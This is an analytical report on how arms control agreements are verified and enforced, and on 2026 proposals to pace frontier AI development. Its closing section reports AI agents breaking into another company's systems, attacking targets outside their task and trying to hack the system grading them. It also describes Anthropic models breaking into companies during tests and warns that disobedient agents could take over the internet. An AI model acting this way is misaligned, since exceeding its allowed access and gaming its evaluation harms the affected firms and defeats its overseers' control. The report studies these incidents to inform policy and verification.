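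When a country falls short of ICAO safety standards, other governments decide how to respond. The American FAA makes its own assessments against those standards. When it downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The European Union goes further and bans some countries' airlines completely.

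This penalty is effective partly because each government can impose it alone, without an international vote. Governments also don't have to decide whether the failings were deliberate. The penalty puts pressure on the people who can fix the problem, since airlines that lose business have reason to demand better regulators. A mistaken penalty does limited damage, because a country can regain its rating by showing that it meets the standard.

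Safety audits can still miss dangerous habits when the paperwork is good. They also provide little information about misuse, so ICAO audits protection against hijacking and sabotage under a separate programme. It keeps those reports confidential because attackers could use them to find an airport's weaknesses.

| System | What it observes | Who observes | How fast | What it can miss | Looks for |
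|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material at declared sites | IAEA | Goals of one month to one year | Secret sites; small losses at large plants | Misuse |
| Additional Protocol | Wider nuclear industry; traces of undeclared work | IAEA | Access within 2 to 24 hours | Sites nobody suspects | Misuse |
| New START, before inspections stopped | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | The other party | Data every six months; up to 18 inspections a year | Small violations; stored warheads; short-range weapons | Misuse |
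| Biological declarations | Laboratories, vaccine plants and outbreaks | Each government reports on itself | Yearly | Anything a government leaves out | Both, weakly |
| Aviation safety audits | Government supervision of airlines | ICAO and other governments | Often years between full audits | Bad practice behind good paperwork; deliberate attacks | Failure |

### Why states refuse inspectors

More intrusive inspections would close some of these gaps, but governments often refuse them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a state that its rival is complying, but not so much that it shows how to defeat that rival. No agreement is possible if no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

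In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. A deal without inspections is possible if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is what the cheat gains by arming successfully rather than being punished, and *δ* is slightly below 1 because future payoffs count for less. The left side is the chance that an attempt is discovered multiplied by the most a cheat can lose. The right side is the expected gain from trying.

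Suppose two rivals have 100 units to divide. War would leave the watching state with 50 and the other state with 30, so a deal saves 20. The other state could get 90 if it armed, which is 60 more than it would get from war. The watching state has to detect a larger share of failed attempts to arm when its rival can arm faster. If each attempt uses 1 unit and *δ* is 0.99, that share is 17% when an attempt has a 10% chance of success and 44% when it has a 20% chance.

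Now suppose that attempts succeed 20% of the time and satellites detect only 30% of the failures. The state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where its defences are weak. If every extra 10 percentage points of detection shifts 2 units of a war's outcome to the watching state, a deal is possible with detection between about 48% and 75%. If every 10 points shifts 5 units, no deal works, because deterring cheating would then take about 55% detection, and the watching state would prefer to attack once detection passed about 48%.

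The model explains why a state with nothing to hide might still refuse inspectors. It also suggests that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides have many. Cheating is harder to recognise when a technology has civilian uses. Vaynman later studied this problem across many technologies with Tristan Volpe.

### Three historical tests

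Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either could have helped his enemies kill or overthrow him. Saddam's fear of this was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was supporting his opponents. In recordings captured after the invasion, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

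American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this false alarm contributed to the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors with unlimited access could have satisfied the United States at a small fraction of the war's cost. This is harder to establish, because the American-led team they cite as an example searched the country under an occupation that had removed Saddam's government. The United States also wanted him gone, so it might have rejected even a report that found no weapons.

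Their second case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain sight, so newspapers and spies could detect any serious violation. Armies were much harder to count because conscripts could be recalled from civilian life, and limits on air forces faced the problem that airliners could be converted to military use. France insisted on inspections, which the Allies had already used in defeated Germany. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

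Governments accepted limits on battleships, which were among the most valued weapons of the time, partly because ships were easy to count. Military value alone therefore does not explain why they failed to ban bombers, though it was probably the larger obstacle.

Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but talks on similar limits succeeded in 1972, after better satellites had made missile silos easy to count. The Soviet Union had also nearly caught up with the American missile force by then, which gave both sides other reasons to agree.

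The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles are a better test, because the weapons stayed the same between rounds. These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites alone were not enough for verification. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive factories. In the second round, the Americans asked for constant access to only one missile factory and developed a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. However, Gorbachev had come to power between the rounds, so better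 inspection methods may not fully explain the agreement.

All these cases concern deliberate cheating. The main version of the model leaves out accidents because it assumes that a state that complies never appears to cheat. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their main results, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state might be punished even if it complied. If a single false alarm ended an agreement for good, an agreement that states honored would last about 100 years on average at a false-alarm rate of 1% a year, but only five years at 20%. An agreement on an accident-prone technology therefore needs a way to investigate an event before anyone retaliates.

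## Studies that compare many agreements

Some researchers have compared many agreements to find out which factors matter most. None set out to measure the effect of accidents, but their results are still relevant to whether failure and misuse rates matter much compared with military value and ease of inspection.

### Military value and horror

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) summarise 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They conclude that a restriction's success depends on how desirable and feasible it is. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to stability. A restriction is more feasible if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in practice, states can see whether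 others are complying, and only a few states have to agree.

They call military value the most important factor. States have banned gas and kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible but far more effective.

Scharre and Lamberth give a motive for each attempt at arms control, such as sparing civilians or avoiding an arms race, and preventing accidents is never one of them. This is partly because they study limits on weapons themselves, which excludes the 1963 hotline, the 1971 accidents agreement and the conventions that followed Chernobyl. Some of the motives they list also involve failures. They attribute the ban on cluster munitions to civilian casualties, but many of those casualties come from duds. They attribute the ban on intermediate-range missiles to strategic stability, and these missiles leave so little warning time that a false alarm is especially dangerous.

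Scharre and Lamberth rate four of the 13 attempts to protect civilians as outright failures, but none of the eight attempts to preserve strategic stability. Shared risk could explain the difference, since instability threatens both rivals. But if the four failures were distributed at random among the 21 attempts, all four would fall in the civilian group about 12% of the time. Most of the stability agreements also had an easier task, because they depended mainly on two superpowers in peacetime.

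### Gas and bombing in the Second World War

An accident helped end one attempt at restraint. In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, but Hitler held back from attacking British cities. On 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides were soon attacking each other's civilians. Yet neither side used its large stocks of poison gas against the other on the battlefield, though Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust.

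Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can coordinate most easily on simple limits. "No gas" was unambiguous. The limits on bombing allowed attacks on factories and railways near people's homes, so a stray bomb could look like a decision to attack civilians. A few uses of gas in Poland in 1939, possibly accidental or unauthorised, did not start a gas war, although Poland's defeat within weeks may also explain this.

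The comparison supports the view that accidents undermine agreements when they look like violations, and suggests that this danger is greatest when a rule allows some use of the weapon. But the mistake over London was probably not the only cause, because British bombers had already been attacking industrial targets in Hamburg, Cologne and other cities so inaccurately that they were in effect bombing the cities.

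Gas also shows that countries do not always give up a weapon when it fails. At the Battle of Loos in 1915, British gas blew back onto British troops. Armies soon made this less common by firing gas in shells. Scharre and Lamberth think restraint held in the Second World War mainly because governments had learned that gas would invite retaliation without changing the outcome. Gas had caused less than 1% of the deaths in the First World War.

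### Telling weapons from civilian technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why some technologies are easier to inspect than others. They build on Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections must reveal cheating without exposing a state's weaknesses.

If outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they need more information to detect cheating. Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable the uses are by how the technology looks, how states produce and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. They also consider how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspectors of a more widespread technology can learn more about things the treaty does not cover. When the uses are very hard to tell apart and the technology is very widespread, they expect a "dead zone" in which agreement fails.

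| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreement possible with limited inspections: aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | Dead zone: biotechnology since 1953 |

States accepted IAEA inspectors partly because nuclear technology is kept separate from conventional weapons, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

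Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on all 24 technologies they count as modern weapons or weapon platforms. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 episodes. Five episodes were in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, and the later periods of biotechnology and space technology. Of these, only biotechnology had an arms control agreement.

Long-range rockets provide stronger evidence, because the technology changed category while the rivals stayed the same. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and looked different from space rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections,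 and the two sides agreed on limits. Memories of the Cuban crisis were fresher in 1964, so fear of nuclear war alone cannot explain why they agreed in the 1970s.

Near-parity in missiles or the better satellites that Coe and Vaynman credit could also explain the agreement. But Vaynman and Volpe think satellites contributed little to the new ability to tell the rockets apart.

The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward exception to Vaynman and Volpe's theory. States signed it where the theory predicts failure, perhaps because they saw little military value in biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe still count it in favour of their theory because its lack of verification made it a flawed agreement.

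Their classification of military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones is also debatable, because in 1932 an airliner with bombs could serve as a bomber. Moving the aircraft of that period into the dead zone would help the theory, though, since the disarmament talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe do not include accident risk among their variables, and they assume other influences stay equal. Their results are good evidence that ease of inspection matters, but do not show that failure rates are unimportant.

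### Opposed aims and political change

Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the main obstacle to arms control is political, because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while Russia and China want to replace it. Following the strategist Colin Gray, he says rivals need arms control most when they are least able to agree on it. He adds that the Soviet Union often cheated and built up its offensive missiles after signing the 1972 treaty on missile defences. If he is right, even frequent failures of a dangerous technology will not lead these rivals to agree.

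The failure to replace New START fits this account, but opposed aims cannot easily explain why the same rivals agree about one technology and not another. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles and bombers. The talks they held that year on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe attribute that failure to the difficulty of identifying the weapons, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

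Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the superpowers negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles during a tense period and despite unresolved Soviet violations of earlier agreements. This weakens the claim that rivals cannot agree, but it does not address Trachtenberg's complaint that such agreements bring the United States little benefit.

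Trachtenberg supports regular communication with Russia and China, as long as it does not become negotiation. Governments that want different international orders can still share an interest in avoiding a war by mistake. His argument therefore applies more strongly to caps on weapons than to hotlines and warnings of missile launches.

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political change inside a rival state can also help arms control by making outsiders less certain how the rival will behave. States that used to trust each other may then want a written agreement with light monitoring, while states that used to expect cheating may risk an agreement with intensive monitoring.

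Suppose a state gains 20 units from a monitored agreement if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival tries to cheat. If the state thinks cheating is 90% likely, it expects to lose 7 units and refuses. If a new leader in the rival state lowers that estimate to 60%, it expects to gain 2 and may sign, even though it still thinks cheating is more likely than not.

Vaynman uses the 1987 missile treaty as an example. American officials were unsure what the new Soviet leaders intended, while Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's domestic political troubles. A reactor at Chernobyl had exploded the year before, so someone who studied only accidents might attribute the treaty to the disaster, when political change had made it possible.

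### Why causes are hard to establish

A comparison's findings can depend on which agreements it includes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five existing arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group. It concludes that verification is essential. Because the paper includes no failed negotiations, its cases can suggest how agreements work but not why states reach them. The evidence on detection is also mixed. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work before inspectors confirmed violations, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

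Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Vaynman and Volpe treat the anti-satellite talks as failures because no treaty resulted, while Scharre and Lamberth count the same period as a success because both superpowers held back from widespread deployment. Researchers studying whether danger leads to restraint could reach opposite conclusions depending on which definition they used.

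Agreements that follow accidents are weak evidence that accidents lead to agreements, unless researchers also count the accidents that no agreement followed. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. If these had been spread randomly over that period, about half of all years would have had at least one. An agreement soon after an accident could therefore be a coincidence, especially if it does not address the accident's cause.

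Another difficulty is that unreliable weapons, such as germs and balloon-dropped bombs, are often less useful. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successful bans cover weapons of little military value. If the least reliable weapons are nearly always the least valuable, comparing more weapons will not show whether bans succeed because the weapons are unreliable or because they have little value.

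Later estimates of failure rates may also measure something that negotiators never considered. Random errors in those estimates make real effects look smaller. If errors accounted for half of the variation between the estimates, a simple comparison would show only about half of the true effect.

Finally, there are too few technologies for a precise test. Suppose that 12 of Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies were accident-prone, and that being accident-prone raised the chance of an agreement from 40% to 60%. A standard statistical test would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need nearly 200 technologies for an 80% chance. If a study of 24 technologies found no effect, that would therefore be weak evidence that failure rates do not matter.

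### Two closer comparisons

Comparing two dangers from the same technology removes some of these problems. For example, the rules against diverting plutonium from civil reactors are stricter than the rules against reactor accidents. The usefulness and spread of reactors cannot explain this difference, because both sets of rules apply to the same technology. Governments' intentions and the bargaining power of the nuclear states probably explain more of it. The comparison still cannot isolate the effect of the failure rate, because the two dangers also differ in the kind of harm they cause.

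Civil and military aircraft share much of their engineering, but the Chicago Convention's safety standards apply to civil aircraft, while governments mostly regulate their own air forces. Military flying is usually more dangerous, so accident rates alone don't explain this difference. Military value and secrecy probably explain much of it. But in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules against dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships and aircraft, because a collision there could have started a war. They made no such agreement about ordinary military crashes, which mostly kill a country's own crews.

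## Proposed limits on frontier AI

No treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down, and by the end of November the American, Chinese and British governments had all made promises or proposals.

### The calls for restraint

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies were using it to build their next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident that July, when AI agents (models that independently carry out tasks on computers) belonging to Anthropic's rival OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

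Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company with employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which might require antitrust waivers (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and those talks might cover a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026). OpenAI head Sam Altman and xAI head Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

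The American government chose voluntary commitments. At the end of September, six technology executives signed a one-page White House accord, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes as legally unenforceable. Companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could therefore comply while holding their models to different standards.

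In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims that cover both failure and misuse: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check the developers, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

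G20 leaders would agree the compact at a summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Amodei warned in his September essay that a swarm of disobedient agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends two months before the summit.

### Known failures and misuse

The July break-in was a failure rather than misuse, because nobody at OpenAI intended it. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Anthropic's own models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that Anthropic disclosed a further case in September.

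The OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei finds this only slightly reassuring, because more capable agents that were just as disobedient could have caused a catastrophe. If he is right, harm has been small so far more because the agents' abilities are limited than because they are obedient.

There is also evidence of deliberate misuse. In September, Anthropic reported that people had tried to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and weapons development, including research that could have led to biological weapons. Burnham said Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Part of that increase may reflect better reporting.

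None of this is a failure rate or a misuse rate. Companies have disclosed a few break-ins, but calculating a rate also requires the number of runs that could have gone wrong, as it does for laboratory accidents. Governments have not agreed on a failure rate for AI, or even on what to count.

AI accidents could also be hard to tell from attacks. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, Chinese officials would have to decide whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack by the US government. The company's own records might be the best evidence.

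Experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, so he rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, told Burnham that AI could outpace people's ability to control it but that this was "highly uncertain". Its letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, also says there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

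### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 24 September, the day he welcomed President Xi to Washington, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). The visit nevertheless produced agreements to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American announcement, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both agreements from the Chinese side.

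Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin.

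Fear of failure and misuse may have helped change Trump's position. KJZZ reports that he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of a growing number of technology outages. But voters in that month's midterm elections had also shown that they opposed unlimited growth of data centres, so he had domestic reasons to sound more cautious.

The incident channel resembles the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement but is vaguer, since that agreement described the incidents each side had to report. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a clear threshold, a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing failure and later say it had not seemed serious enough to report.

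### How long a pause could last

A pause would require much more than a warning channel. Under Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of such agreements to examine how long both countries would find a pause worthwhile.

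In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of the follower's progress would come from ideas that spread from the leader, but that help would fade as the gap closed, and the follower's own research is slow.

Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader then has to discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time it has to do so the response window.

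The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles a country's research capacity every year. The gap between the two countries' paused models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later can close it faster. The window is 8.6 months after a year of honest pausing and 5.7 months after two years.

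A country's incentive to cheat depends on what it stands to gain. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and a further 4 to sole control of the technology. The countries split the 4 equally if both pause or both race. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What a country does | What its rival does | Chance of catastrophe | Country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
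| Pauses | Pauses | 10% | 2.5 |
| Advances | Keeps waiting | 20% | 3.2 |
| Keeps waiting | Advances | 20% | 0.6 |
| Advances | Advances | 40% | 1.0 |

For example, if both pause, each has a 90% chance of gaining a value of 3 and loses 0.2, for an expected value of 2.5. Without monitoring, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

Monitoring can change whether cheating is worthwhile. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if inspectors miss it, but only 1.0 if they catch it in time, because its rival restarts. If the chance of catching it is 32%, cheating is worth about 2.5 on average, the same as complying. Reaching 32% in a shorter window takes more intensive inspection, which costs more. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

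| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Do both countries accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, the last date at which the agreement can hold. Gan then varies the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month at which an agreement can hold |
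|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, with no help from its ideas | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous, and so more valuable. With cheaper monitoring, the agreement does not break down at month 31.8. Gan assumes a planned pause of 36 months, and after month 31.8 the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

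Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Gan's dates do not rule this out, because the example stops AI at an earlier stage of development. But Plan A would need some way to keep the response window open. A freeze on new chips would remove the reason the window shrinks, though it would also limit how much AI ordinary customers could use.

A government might also want more protection than a 32% chance of detection. At that level, 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed, and the agreement relies on rivals deciding that cheating isn't worth the risk. Monitoring that reduced the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would cost about 5.2, more than three times what either country would pay.

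Other assumptions make the dates even less certain. The model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in its main example a leader that failed to respond for the whole 36 months would still reach the final stage of development first. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, so it cannot show whether accidents that look like cheating would cause an agreement to collapse. Even when a pause can hold, mutual racing is also an equilibrium.

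### If the danger is higher or lower

The dates in the tables are based on risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, which Gan chose for illustration. The paper also includes a more detailed scenario, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measured failure rate.

In that scenario, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% if they first pause for 36 months. The countries have much more to gain from an agreement, but the agreement is harder to enforce. Because catastrophe is so likely, rejoining the race is worth −0.2 to a country that discovers cheating, which is less than continuing to wait is worth, even if the rival takes sole control. The rival knows this, so it can cheat without fear of a response.

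Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive. An agreement can therefore hold only between those two times.

If full-speed development instead has a 25% chance of catastrophe, a race between the two countries has a 28% chance. The threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but cooperation is worth less. An agreement can hold only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

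In Gan's model, a higher failure rate makes a pause more valuable, but it can also make the punishment for cheating too dangerous to carry out. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing includes only the increase in the pause's value, because a firm can punish its rival without restarting a deadly race. The longest agreement in Gan's paper occurs under the illustrative risks, where a race is more dangerous than in the 25% case and less dangerous than in the 75% case. The three sets of risks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not identify an ideal level of danger.

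The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens after one country finishes developing its AI. In the 75% scenario, a 24-month mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes, but the chance is 79% if the other programme continues.

### What inspectors could check

Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in audited clusters of chips and would have to make their research transparent.

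Chips would take the place of plutonium in such a system, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. A given amount of plutonium is enough for a bomb whatever its owner says it is for. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, do safety research or train a forbidden model, so counting them shows only what a country could do. Baker therefore suggests building mechanisms into advanced chips that would help verify how the chips are used without exposing private data. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms and look for chips at undeclared sites.

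These mechanisms still needed research when Baker wrote about them in 2023. In November 2026, Gan still treated the technical effectiveness of this kind of monitoring as an open question.

Governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, but Baker argues that they have accepted comparable intrusions before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting large data centres would cost no more than the inspections that states already accept under nuclear safeguards.

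Nuclear practice also suggests starting with a limited inspection system and expanding it, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered a country's whole nuclear industry, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. An early inspection system for AI could cover a few large data centres, which would give both sides practice before the stakes rose.

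The task may get harder, however, as better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power, because most of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas. If that is realistic, inspectors would have to find a fairly small hidden programme within months.

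Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by November 2026, and OpenAI has promised evaluators similar access. Evaluators who see how a company trains its models can learn things that counting chips would not reveal. But they work there with the company's consent, and a rival government would have little reason to trust their findings.

### The case against pacing

Slowing down would delay AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that extra time would reduce it substantially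 would therefore favor the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a year of safety research would not change it, would oppose it.

Critics also suspect that limits would protect the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slowing it. This objection is stronger against voluntary coordination between companies than against laws that elected governments write and enforce.

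A similar objection has come from China, where the state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back the country's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

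In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, which gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. Chip restrictions might slow growth that much. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't need the leader's ideas would catch up in only 4.4 months. The restrictions that make a pause safer for the United States therefore require China to accept a lasting disadvantage.

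Many opponents fear that a rival would carry on while the United States slowed down. The model partly supports this fear, but the effect of slowing down alone depends on when and how a country does it. A rule that slowed the leader whenever its monthly risk became too high would cut its own programme's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. If the follower kept racing, however, the total risk would rise from 80% to 97%, because the follower could draw level at the most dangerous stage. A 12-month pause by the leader at the start, with more safety research, would instead reduce the total to 29%. These results assume that once one country finishes, neither programme poses any further danger.

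Others doubt the risk is high enough to justify such limits. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Some critics dismissed earlier warnings from AI companies as hype. The 2026 incidents weaken the claim that the danger is purely imaginary, but they do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

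Some critics instead doubt that pacing goes far enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate" and thinks its effort to lead on safety also encourages other companies to race. On this view, pacing could make a dangerous race look responsible without making it safe.
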